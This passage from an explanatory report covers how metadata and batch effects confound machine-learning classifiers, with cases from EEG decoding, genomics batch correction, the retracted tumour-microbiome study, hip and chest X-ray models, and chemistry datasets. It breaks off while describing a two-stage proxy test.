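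The 2017 paper also claimed that brain signals could help computers classify pictures. It trained a vision model to convert pictures into the codes that its network had derived from EEG, then used these codes to sort pictures from new classes. Li and colleagues replaced the codes with random numbers that were similar within a class and different between classes. On 30 new classes, this gave 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.9% without conversion. Palazzo and colleagues reply that the random codes contained class information by design, whereas the EEG network had to find it in the recordings. That is true, but the network may have found that information in the timing of the blocks.

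### Later work

The dispute has since moved to averaged signals. Averaging many trials of one class reduces noise and should make a real response easier to detect. Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, tried this on a large dataset without the confound. Some methods did better than chance, but EEG-ChannelNet did not. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024), in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''*, call the procedure "ineffective and unfair". Jeffrey Siskind of Purdue University co-wrote all the critical papers, and the replies all come from the original team, so new recordings by an independent group would be especially useful.

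It is unclear how common the problem is. Li and colleagues judged that, of 122 papers that classify EEG data, about a third had it, about a third did not, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. Palazzo and colleagues fairly object that Li and colleagues do not say which papers belong in which group. Li and colleagues also describe about a dozen cases in which the people who made a dataset had designed their blocks carefully for their own study, and the confound appeared only when others reused the data to train classifiers. The same can happen with many kinds of data besides EEG.

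Randomising the order does not prevent duplication, which can arise when people see the same picture many times. In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025) studied a Stanford University dataset in which ten people saw 72 pictures from six classes, each 72 times. With a random split, a model can score well by recognising individual pictures. At least 18 of the 19 papers they found that used the dataset had tested their models on pictures already used in training.

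Kilgallen and colleagues trained models from these papers and tested each one on both pictures seen in training and new ones. They estimate that the usual procedure, testing on familiar pictures, had overstated accuracy by 4.46 to 7.42%, with larger errors for the more accurate models. With this procedure, models could even "decode" made-up categories to which the team had assigned pictures arbitrarily. The remedy, which Spampinato and colleagues had already used, is to keep every response to a test picture out of the training data, for example by reserving one picture per class for testing.

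## Genomics: chips, processing dates and sequencing centres

Genetic measurements vary with the day, the chip and the machine, and laboratories routinely use statistical methods to remove this variation. These methods work well when every batch contains a similar mix of classes, but they can erase real differences or create false ones when batch and class are confounded.

In an early case, Spielman and colleagues (2007) reported that about a quarter of 4,197 genes differed in average expression (activity in the cell) between people of European and Asian ancestry. Akey, Biswas and colleagues read the creation dates in the headers of the raw data files and found that the laboratory had processed nearly all the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all the Asian ones in 2005 and 2006 (*On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, 2007).

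Akey and colleagues then estimated what share of genes differed in each of four comparisons. If no gene differs, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a surplus of small p-values gives a lower limit for the share of genes that do differ.

| Comparison | Genes estimated to differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Years of processing, all samples | 94% |
| European and Asian samples, adjusted for year | 0% |
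| Years of processing, European samples only | 79% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of a batch effect, because everyone in that comparison has the same ancestry. Ancestry and year almost coincided, so adjusting for year also removed any real difference between the populations, and the 0% therefore does not show that they are alike. Akey and colleagues conclude only that the differences in these data cannot be attributed to biology alone. In their reply, Spielman and Cheung accept that batch and population were completely confounded and that the randomisation described in their paper had not taken place. They defend their results on other grounds, including a study by another group.

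### Lean and obese men on separate chips

DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, helps control which genes are active. A widely used chip measures it at more than 485,000 sites and holds 12 samples, in two columns of six. In *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* (2014), Buhule, Minster and colleagues used this chip to look for sites where methylation differs between lean and obese Samoan men. In their first run, samples from the 46 lean men and the 46 obese men were on separate chips.

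The team noticed early on that readings rose from the first row of each chip to the sixth, a sign of a batch effect. They corrected for chip and row with ComBat, a standard program for removing batch effects, and checked the result on samples they had measured twice. The two measurements agreed better after the correction, so the team compared the groups. A conference accepted an abstract of the findings.

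But the number of significant sites seemed too high, and the layout worried the researchers. They ran a second pilot with another 46 lean and 46 obese men, this time spreading the two groups evenly over the chips and rows and balancing each chip by age and home region.

| | Separate chips | Balanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tested | 469,507 | 469,328 |
| Significant before correction | 25,650 | 0 |
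| Significant after correction | 94,191 | 0 |

The significance threshold was a false discovery rate of 5%, so only about one in 20 of the listed sites should be a false alarm. This holds only if the groups differ in nothing else that affects the readings.

The repeat measurements were falsely reassuring. Better agreement between two copies of one sample shows that the correction removed some technical noise, but not whether a difference between lean and obese men comes from their weight or from their chips. The team got a better warning by extracting the four main patterns of variation from the data and testing what each was associated with. In the first run, one pattern was associated with both chip and obesity before the correction, and two were afterwards. In the balanced run, three patterns were associated with the chip before the correction and none afterwards.

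The two runs used different men, so the second was not a repeat of the first. The men in the second run were about two and a half to three years younger on average, and its obese men had a slightly lower average body mass index (35.1 instead of 37.0). Buhule and colleagues think it unlikely that such small differences could account for 94,191 sites, which seems right. They suggest measuring the same samples in both layouts, which would have been a cleaner test. Finding no sites in the second run also does not prove that methylation is unrelated to obesity, since 92 men may be too few to reveal small differences.

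### How ComBat works

ComBat is based on a simple model of each measurement. For a given gene or site, as *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* sets out, the model is:

Y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the gene's overall level, and Xβ is the effect of known characteristics of the sample, such as its class. The batch adds a shift, γ, and multiplies the random noise, ε, by a scale, δ. Each batch has its own shift and scale for every gene. The correction has four steps.

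1. For each gene, the program estimates the overall level, the class effect and the general spread of the values. It subtracts the first two from every measurement and divides by the third, which puts all genes on a common scale.
2. In each batch, it calculates how far a gene's values now lie above or below zero, and how widely they vary. These are first estimates of the shift and the scale.
3. It adjusts these estimates using the other genes. With only a few samples in a batch, the estimates for a single gene are unreliable, so the program pulls them towards the values typical of that batch. It treats the shifts as following a normal distribution and the squared scales as following an inverse gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers (*Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays* gives the details). *Batch correction of microarray data substantially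 improves the identification of genes* describes this pooling as borrowing information, and credits it with making the method usable for small batches.
4. It subtracts the adjusted shift and divides by the adjusted scale. Finally it restores the gene's original spread, its overall level and the class effect.

Researchers call the characteristics in X "protected" because the program sets their estimated effect aside in the first step and puts it back in the last. If the class is not protected, the program treats all differences between batches as technical, including those that arise because one batch contains more of one class.

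### Why the batch effect and the class effect cannot be separated

Suppose a laboratory measures all its class A samples on Monday and all its class B samples on Tuesday. One gene averages 10 on Monday and 14 on Tuesday. The data then provide a single equation with two unknowns:

class effect + day effect = 4

A class effect of 4 and a day effect of 0 fit the data perfectly, but so do 0 and 4, or 7 and −3. Measuring more samples would only make the estimate of their sum more precise. Pooling across genes does not help either, because every gene was measured on the same two days.

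If the researchers leave the class unprotected, ComBat gives both days the same average and erases any real difference between the classes. If they protect it, the equations have no unique solution. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* protected the class in its tests, except when batch and class coincided completely.

Partial confounding also causes problems, even though the equations then have a solution. In the example from the start of this report, Monday has 90 As and 10 Bs, and Tuesday has 10 As and 90 Bs. Suppose Bs average 1 unit higher than As and the day has no effect. Tuesday's average is still 0.8 higher than Monday's because Tuesday has more Bs. An unprotected correction removes that 0.8 and leaves a class difference of only 0.36.

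With the class protected, the estimated difference is right on average, but it depends heavily on the ten Bs from Monday and the ten As from Tuesday. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.24σ. Researchers who then compare 100 As with 100 Bs in the corrected data, as if there had never been any batches, will calculate a standard error of 0.14σ. This makes their test statistic too large by a factor of 1.67. A gene that does not differ between the classes now has a 24% chance of a p-value below 0.05. On a chip with 450,000 sites, none of which truly differs, about 39,000 would pass a false discovery rate of 5%. (This calculation assumes normally distributed noise and leaves out the pooling across genes.)

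Something similar may explain why the number of significant sites rose in the Samoan study. Buhule and colleagues do not report whether they protected obesity. Without that protection, ComBat should have brought the chip averages together and removed most of the difference between the groups, so the jump to 94,191 sites suggests that they did protect it. It is less clear how the program found a solution with lean and obese men on separate chips. The repeat measurements, which came last in the layout, may have created a small overlap.

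### Thousands of sites from a random layout

Many sites in the Samoan study differed before the correction, but none did in a pilot that Price and Robinson (2018) describe in *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned*. The pilot concerned the gene MTHFR, whose enzyme helps supply the chemical groups used in methylation. Two variants of the gene make the enzyme less active. The researchers compared ten placentas with one variant, ten with the other and ten with neither.

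To save money, they had placed these 30 samples at random on seven chips that held 84 samples in total, most of them for other research questions. Each chip held only about four of the 30 on average, so despite the random placement, each variant was spread thinly and unevenly over the chips and rows.

Before the correction, no site differed significantly between the groups. Price and Robinson used ComBat to correct for row and then for chip, while preserving differences between the variant groups. After the correction, 9,612 sites differed significantly for one variant and 19,214 for the other. The two main patterns of variation in the data, which had shown no link to the groups, were now strongly associated with them. ComBat had estimated shifts and scales for six rows and seven chips from 30 samples, and the final test did not account for the uncertainty in those estimates.

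To repair the analysis, the researchers added 29 other placentas from the same chips, which gave them 59 samples for estimating the batch effects. They also merged the six rows into three pairs. They suspected that the row effect arose because the chips stand upright for about three hours while liquids wash over them. None of the added placentas fitted the three original groups, so the team protected the two gene variants separately instead of the group. When they compared the original 30 samples again, the p-values were spread almost evenly, as expected if nothing differs.

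The team changed the sample size, the row categories and the protected variable all at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Dropping the group as a protected variable could have removed much of the false signal by itself, and the original 30 samples might have been enough. Price and Robinson note that they could have avoided the inflated results by leaving the data uncorrected and including row and chip in the final statistical model.

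Protecting the class carries a further risk when the data will be used to train a classifier. Researchers often correct a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data, and *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* follows this practice because it is common. In that order, the labels of the test samples influence the data on which the model is tested.

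### Cancer types and sequencing centres

The best-known dispute over such a correction concerns microbes in tumours. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched for microbial DNA and RNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of sequenced tumour and blood samples. Most reads (the short fragments that sequencing machines produce) from a tumour are human, so the team took those that had not matched the human genome and compared them with known microbes. They then trained classifiers on the counts for 1,993 genera (groups of related species). Most classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate at telling one cancer type from all others. The team proposed that blood tests could use these microbial signatures to diagnose cancer, and a start-up grew out of the work.

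Several centres sequenced the samples, and the cancer types were spread unevenly across the centres, so centre and cancer type were partly confounded. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that the samples of ten types came only from the University of North Carolina, while Washington University sequenced only four types.

The team used Voom-SNM to remove the differences between centres. Voom converts counts to a logarithmic scale, and SNM (supervised normalisation) estimates and removes the effects of named technical variables. Both steps can turn zeros into other numbers. If the procedure lowers every value from one centre by 0.2, a microbe that nobody detected anywhere will have a value 0.2 lower in that centre's samples than in the others. A model can use this value to identify the centre, and can often infer the cancer type from the centre.

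*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports many such artificial values, including some for Hepandensovirus, a virus of shrimp. In the raw data, all 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, had zero reads from this virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the more than 17,000 other samples had a value that low or lower. The virus was the most important feature in one of the classifiers for that cancer.

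They then tested the whole approach on data without any microbes. They selected 66 genera and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, and replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values. Using the original team's code, they trained a classifier for each of 32 cancer types. The median sensitivity (the share of cases that a classifier finds) was 0.94, and the median specificity (the share of other samples that it correctly rejects) was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, the new classifier did at least as well as the original. This is a metadata-only baseline in the broad sense, since the features recorded no detected microbe.

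Gihawi and colleagues do not know exactly where the information about cancer type entered the data. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the correction for technical variables such as the sequencing centre. But the centre cannot fully explain the shrimp virus values. Nine other cancer types also came only from North Carolina, so a correction for the centre alone should have given many more than 77 other samples the same low value. A narrower technical variable or a mistake in applying the code may have contributed.

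The critics also reported that many of the supposedly microbial reads were human, because some bacterial reference genomes contain stretches of human DNA. In three cancer types that they recounted, more than 90% of the original counts of ten or above were at least ten times too high. The raw counts were therefore unreliable even before normalisation.

### The original team's reply

The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They point out that they never gave the cancer types to the normalisation program, so it could not have copied them into the data directly. They also trained new classifiers separately within each of seven sequencing centres, once on the raw counts and once on the normalised ones. The two sets of classifiers had equivalent AUCs and relied on similar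 genera. Results were also similar with ConQuR, a newer correction method designed for microbiome data.

If all the samples come from one sequencing centre, a model cannot use the centre to predict the cancer type. But the samples may still differ by batch, because the centre may have sequenced different cancers in different months or with different reagents, or received them from different hospitals. In the samples that Gihawi and colleagues reanalysed, the average read was 67 DNA letters long for bladder cancer and 98 for breast cancer. Read length could affect how many human fragments a program misclassifies as bacterial.

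Sepich-Poore and colleagues dispute that human DNA explains their results. They found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their original database, and their classifiers did equally well without the affected genera. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a little contamination can matter. The human sequences in bacterial genomes are often ones that repeat many times in the human genome, so a single contaminated stretch can match tens of thousands of reads. The original team's best evidence that some signal remains comes from repeating its analysis after removing human reads much more thoroughly. It could still distinguish cancer types within each centre it examined.

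However, the comparisons within centres do not rule out the problem shown by the test on all-zero data. The published classifiers were trained on normalised data that combined many centres, and Gihawi and colleagues found the artificial values in that data. A model could do well on raw counts within a centre even if much of its near-perfect accuracy across centres came from the normalisation.

The team also shuffled the labels as a control, and accuracy fell as expected. This control can detect a program that copies labels into the data, provided the labels are shuffled before normalisation. It cannot detect a shortcut through the sequencing centre, because shuffling also breaks the correlation between the labels and the centre, so accuracy would fall even for a model that used only the centre.

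### The retraction and later assessments

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024, when it had 610 citations. According to the notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert reviewers examined the criticism and the authors' response, and confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". The notice does not specify which of the two errors was decisive. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the study, later called it warranted but maintained that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

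Austin and Korem, who helped write the team's reply, have since challenged part of the criticism. *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025) argues that an absent microbe can acquire a value linked to the label without any error. They use a common transformation that divides each microbe's share of a sample by the geometric mean of all the shares, then takes the logarithm. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers first add a tiny number to every share.

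In their simulation, 50 samples from one class contained 30 microbes each, and 50 from the other class contained 20. One further microbe was absent from all 100. After the transformation, its median value was −9.8 in the first class and −6.8 in the second, and the two sets of values did not overlap. The program transformed each sample separately and without using the labels, but the value it gave the absent microbe depended on how varied the rest of the sample was.

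Austin and Korem applied the same transformation to the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues used as examples. For three of them, including the shrimp virus, the transformed values differed between the groups. They conclude that such values alone do not prove that information about the label leaked into the data, but add that their analysis does not validate the original study or its normalisation.

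Their general point is correct, and it weakens the claim that the all-zero data contained no information. The suspicion of a shortcut remains, however, because the variety of microbes counted in a sample may depend on where and how a laboratory sequenced it, or on how much human DNA the program misread. The transformation also gives different values to samples with different contents, so it does not readily explain why 71 samples received an identical number.

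The retraction has affected later studies too. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, who had used the data to predict survival and drug responses, withdrew their paper in September 2025. Their *Retraction Note* (2025) reports that they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. Recent reviews mostly agree with the critics of the 2020 study but allow that some tumours may contain microbes. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* warns that differences between sequencing centres can be decisive when a sample contains very little microbial DNA. *The new microbiome on the block* cites decades of experiments that support the presence of microbes in at least a few types of tumour. Ge and colleagues searched all 5,734 whole-genome samples then available and found no evidence of a microbial community in any cancer type, but did find human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical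 cancer, in most cervical tumours.

*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for microbial signatures of cancer types. Ma and colleagues compared two newer sets of microbial counts, one from the original team and one from the critics. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on the direction of the comparison, a type's profile in one set was closer to its profile in the other set than to the profiles of different types. They take this as evidence that the signatures are biological. But both sets of counts come largely from the same sequenced samples, so contamination from a laboratory would appear in both, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for batch effects. They also found that links between microbes and patients' survival were no more common than expected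 by chance.

Agreement between two ways of counting can therefore rule out some errors in the software, but not a shortcut already present in the samples. A more demanding test would be to train a model on tumours from some centres and test it on the same cancer types from others. Austin and Korem also recommend testing across batches. Ten cancer types in the original dataset came only from North Carolina, so testing them this way would require samples sequenced elsewhere.

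## Hip X-rays: scanner, staff and the urgency of the order

Ordinary medical care can tie metadata to a diagnosis without any mistake by an experimenter. Someone who has fallen and cannot stand goes to the emergency department, where a doctor orders an urgent X-ray and the technician on duty takes it with that department's machine. Someone with a sore hip may wait weeks for an appointment at a clinic with a different machine. The person who fell is more likely to have a fracture, so the department, machine, technician and urgency all help to predict one. At Mount Sinai, a group of hospitals in New York, such variables predicted hip fractures better than a model that used the X-rays. When researchers tested the X-ray model on patients with similar records, it did no better than chance.

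Sicker patients also have more recorded data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics and found that those with severe illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy ones. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* points out that very ill patients often have chest X-rays taken lying down with a portable machine, while outpatients stand.

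How strongly the X-ray machine correlates with the label depends on the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for PadChest, a large collection of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital that used machines from two manufacturers. In the paper's training data, collapsed lungs were more than seven times as common in images from one manufacturer's machines (219 of 34,439) as in images from the other's (29 of 34,683). Enlarged hearts were about equally common in both, at 9.3% and 8.7%.

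### Twenty variables from one X-ray

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 Mount Sinai patients, taken between 2008 and 2016. Only 779 of the X-rays (3%) showed a fracture. The team extracted 20 variables from the image files and clinical notes. One was the fracture itself, and five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described how the hospital handled the X-ray, including the department, scanner, technician, radiologist, study date, priority of the order and waiting time.

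The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and used a network trained on everyday photographs to convert it into 2,048 numbers. They reduced these to ten, which captured the main patterns of variation between images, and used them to predict each variable with logistic regression. For most variables with many possible values, they kept only the two most common, so the scanner test was to distinguish between two scanner models.

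The model predicted all 20 variables from the image better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, and 0.79 for whether the order was a priority, which is about the same as the 0.78 for fracture.

These simplifications made training many models practical, but they also favoured the shortcut. Of all the variables, the scanner best predicted eight of the ten numbers that the fracture model received. Shrinking an X-ray to 299 pixels may erase a thin fracture line, but differences in brightness and framing between machines are much more likely to survive. The training data also contained only 572 images with fractures.

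### What the image added

The team then compared how well different kinds of information predicted a fracture. It used only variables known when the X-ray was taken, which excluded, for example, how long a radiologist later took to read it.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient variables | 0.79 |
| Hospital process variables | 0.89 |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 |
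| Patient and hospital process variables | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The hospital process variables alone serve as a metadata-only baseline, and they predicted fractures clearly better than the image did. Adding the image did not improve the prediction, which suggests that most of what the image model had learned about fractures was already in the hospital's records.

Adding the image to a model that had both the patient and process variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. Part of that gain may only make up for a poor fit, because the process variables alone had reached 0.89, and adding patient variables should not make a well-fitted model worse. Compared with the process variables alone, the image and patient variables together added 0.02.

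### Testing on matched patients

Badgeley and colleagues checked whether the image model relied on the patient and process variables by testing the same trained model on four different test sets. Each set contained all 207 fracture images from the original test set and a similar number of images without fractures. For one set, they chose the images without fractures at random. The other three were matched, meaning they chose these images so that the recorded conditions had similar distributions in both classes.

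They measured similarity with Gower's method, which can combine numbers and categories. For a number, the difference between two patients is the gap between their values divided by the variable's range. For a category, the difference is 0 if the values agree and 1 if they don't. The distance between the patients is the average of these differences over all variables.

Suppose the variables are age (with a range of 80 years), sex, scanner and priority, and the fracture patient is an 80-year-old woman with an urgent order. A 60-year-old woman with an urgent order on the same scanner is at a distance of (20/80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.06. An 80-year-old woman with a routine order on that scanner is at a distance of 0.25, so the procedure picks the 60-year-old. It then removes her from the pool and moves on to the next fracture. The matches are approximate, and the aim is to make the two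 groups similar overall.

| Variables balanced between the classes | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (random subsample) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 |

In a random pair of one patient with a fracture and one without, the patient with the fracture is more likely to have had an urgent order or been X-rayed on a particular scanner. A model can often give that patient the higher score by detecting these circumstances. In the fully matched set, both patients tend to be old, to have had the same kind of order and to have been X-rayed on the same scanner, so the circumstances no longer help. The model's AUC on this set was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which was indistinguishable from chance.

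Balancing age and sex barely changed the AUC, so researchers who match only on demographics, as some had done, could have missed the problem. The AUC dropped to 0.67 once the team also balanced body mass index, falls and pain. This step also evened out the odds of a fracture on the two most common scanners, as one would expect if hospitals send patients to different machines according to their symptoms. The drop may therefore partly reflect the scanner, even though the team had not yet matched on it.

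Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions came mainly from the patient and process variables. That is the most likely explanation, but matching also makes the task harder. The patients without fractures now resemble the patients with fractures, so more of them may have thin bones or old injuries that are hard to tell from a new fracture. A model that really detected fractures could therefore lose some accuracy, but its performance should not fall to chance.

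The test does not identify which variable the model relied on, because many of them vary together. It also covers only what the hospital recorded, and recorded reliably. Badgeley and colleagues had to fill in missing values before matching, and a model could pass the test while using a condition that nobody wrote down. (Matching can also guide the recruitment of patients, where it prevents a correlation instead of diagnosing one.)

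### A model that passed

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a much stronger model and got a different result. The AUC was 0.99 on a random subsample and still 0.99 after full matching. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained this model on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, and reported an AUC of 0.994 in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). William Gale and Luke Oakden-Rayner worked on both the model and the Mount Sinai study.

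"Full" matching controlled for fewer variables here because the Adelaide data included fewer. The original test set also came entirely from the emergency department, so a model could not use the department to predict the label. The matched test alone therefore does not rule out a shortcut based on an unrecorded variable.

Stronger evidence comes from how the Adelaide team prepared its images, making two from each X-ray, one per hip. If a patient has one broken hip, the images of the broken and intact hips therefore share the same scanner, technician, date and urgency. Suppose a classifier identified every patient with a fracture but could not tell which hip was broken. The test set had 348 broken hips and 3,006 intact ones. If each patient with a fracture had one of each, every broken hip would tie with 348 intact hips and rank above the other 2,658. Counting each tie as half, the AUC would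 be (2,658 + 174) / 3,006, or about 0.94. Conditions that apply to the whole X-ray, recorded or not, therefore cannot alone produce the model's AUC of 0.994. The model must have used something that differs between the two hips, although it could still have used those conditions in doubtful cases.

Several differences could explain why this model detected fractures and the one at Mount Sinai did not. Gale and colleagues had more than twice as many training images, about 12% of which showed fractures. They combined surgical records with radiology reports to label the images, then had a radiologist check doubtful cases, which brought label accuracy on the test set to over 99.9%. Mount Sinai used a program to extract labels from the clinical notes, and its labels counted a fracture anywhere in the image.

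The Adelaide team also trained a separate network to find the top of the thigh bone and crop the X-ray around it. The fracture model received this region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Cropping removes the edges of the image, where markers and other signs of the machine often appear, and the higher resolution preserves fine cracks. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that both helped, but the two projects differed in too many ways to tell how much each contributed.

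A model can pass a matched test and still be unsafe. MobiHealthNews reported that a model trained on Adelaide data outperformed radiologists in a later evaluation that included X-rays from Stanford, but that further testing revealed errors that would prevent its safe use.

### When urgency is legitimate evidence

The urgency of an order contains real information, because it reflects a doctor's judgement of the patient. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied similar information in 272 types of laboratory test among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type, they compared how well the test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test) predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 174 types, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race.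 Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these.

The hour of a blood test can be more worrying than its result, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Having a test can also be a good sign, as patients who had cholesterol tests, which are common at routine check-ups, were more likely to survive than those who had none.

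Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should model these effects explicitly rather than treat them as noise. That seems right for a hospital predicting which of its own patients are at risk. The hospital knows the time of an order when it makes the prediction, and that time will remain informative as long as doctors keep working in the same way.

The relation is less likely to hold elsewhere. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* notes that test-ordering habits vary between countries and between individual doctors, and calls for checking such models on data from other parts of the world. The relation could also weaken within one hospital if doctors began to order tests on a model's recommendation.

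Urgency causes a different problem when the model picks it up from the image, because the radiologist may then count it twice. A radiologist who consults a fracture model already knows that the order was urgent and that the patient fell. Suppose an urgent order triples the odds of a fracture, and the model's score rises only because the image contains traces of that urgency. Starting from the average risk of 3%, the radiologist should estimate a risk of about 8.5%. If she treats the score as new evidence and triples the odds again, she will estimate 22%.

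Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the other variables as if they were independent. With the patient variables, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the same inputs together. Adding the process variables raised these to 0.90 and 0.91. The losses are small, but AUC measures only how patients rank, and counting the same evidence twice can greatly exaggerate everyone's risk while barely changing their order.

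Badgeley and colleagues think that if a system works without a radiologist, it doesn't matter whether anyone knows that the model uses such variables. It does matter, because a hospital that doesn't know its model depends on the scanner has no reason to retest the model after buying a new scanner.

### Refried beans and current models

A study of knee X-rays tested how well a model can use such traces to predict a label that should have nothing to do with the image. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers also showed that the networks could predict the year of an X-ray without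 further training for diet.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from the researchers' own institution, lists differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site among the likely clues. Diets vary by region, so identifying the clinic helps predict what a patient eats. Removing such clues helped only slightly, because the models then relied on others. Some of these may have been in the knee itself. For instance, men and women differ in bone size and in how much beer they drink, so the 0.73 may not come entirely from metadata. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) reports that the networks also produced misleading saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. A highlighted knee joint is therefore weak evidence that a model has found something medical.

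Newer models still pick up the site and scanner. Many are foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data and reused for many tasks. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested three versions of one network on brain scans from six sites. A simple classifier identified the site from the final layer of a version trained on brain scans, scoring 0.948 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). No clinical or demographic variable scored above 0.41 at any layer.

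An untrained version of the network, with random weights, scored 0.956 at predicting site. The raw scan, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, scored 0.95 without any network, so training had not created the signal. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and diagnosis hardly reduced it. Using identical scanners may not remove it either. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026), one of three batches from a site in Peking differed from the other two, although all three came from identical scanners with the same settings.

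Chest X-rays are just as easy to trace to their source. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell which of four public collections an image came from. They first gave all images the same file format, compression and size, then cropped them to the lungs and covered the upper corners, where markers often appear. The best network was still 99.3% accurate, and 99.0% accurate when given only the lungs and heart.

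A model can identify the scanner without using it for a diagnosis. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared 11 networks for images of blood cells. The scanner was easy to identify from every network's output, but how easy it was had almost no relation to how much accuracy the network lost on other datasets. Since nearly every model's output contains traces of the scanner, it is more useful to check whether the scanner predicts the label in a particular dataset.

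In the PadChest dataset, scanner manufacturer is correlated with collapsed lungs. Pedersen and colleagues looked for signs that MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, uses this correlation. They found patterns consistent with a scanner shortcut, but a letter "R" in the corner of one manufacturer's images could also explain them. The test data contained only four collapsed lungs from that manufacturer's machines, too few for a matched test set to show which explanation was right.

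## Molecules and materials: who made them as a clue to how they perform

A chemist's choice of molecule can reveal who the chemist is. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, recall a meeting at which an experienced colleague glanced at some compounds and said, "that's a Stuart Schreiber molecule". They wondered whether a model could also identify the chemist, and whether it could then predict what a molecule does from who probably made it. Their title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners.

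A scanner or a drifting sensor adds a signal unrelated to the patient or the gas being measured, and researchers can at least try to remove it. But a molecule's structure itself indicates who made it, so researchers can't remove that clue without also removing chemical information.

### From author to activity

ChEMBL is a public database of how strongly compounds act on biological targets, mostly proteins. Much of its data comes from published papers, so most measurements have a list of authors. This list is a rough record of who made or tested a sample, which is a kind of operator metadata, but it may include biologists who designed no molecules. Blevins and Quigley treat each name as a stand-in for a laboratory.

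Laboratories specialise. Brian Blagg's group, for example, has made many relatives of the antibiotic novobiocin to block a protein called Hsp90. A model that recognises the group's style can predict that a new compound in that style was meant to block Hsp90 and has a fair chance of doing so. Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat* describes this as a chain from author to intent, to target, to activity. The model can make the prediction without having learned why molecules bind to proteins.

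### The two-stage proxy test

The two-stage proxy test checks whether a model could predict the label this way. It is the audit method to use when the model is not given the metadata but might infer them.

1. Link every compound to its metadata, in this case the authors of the paper that reported it.
2. Divide the compounds into training and test data.
3. Train a first model to predict the metadata from the structure. For each compound, it gives a probability for every author.
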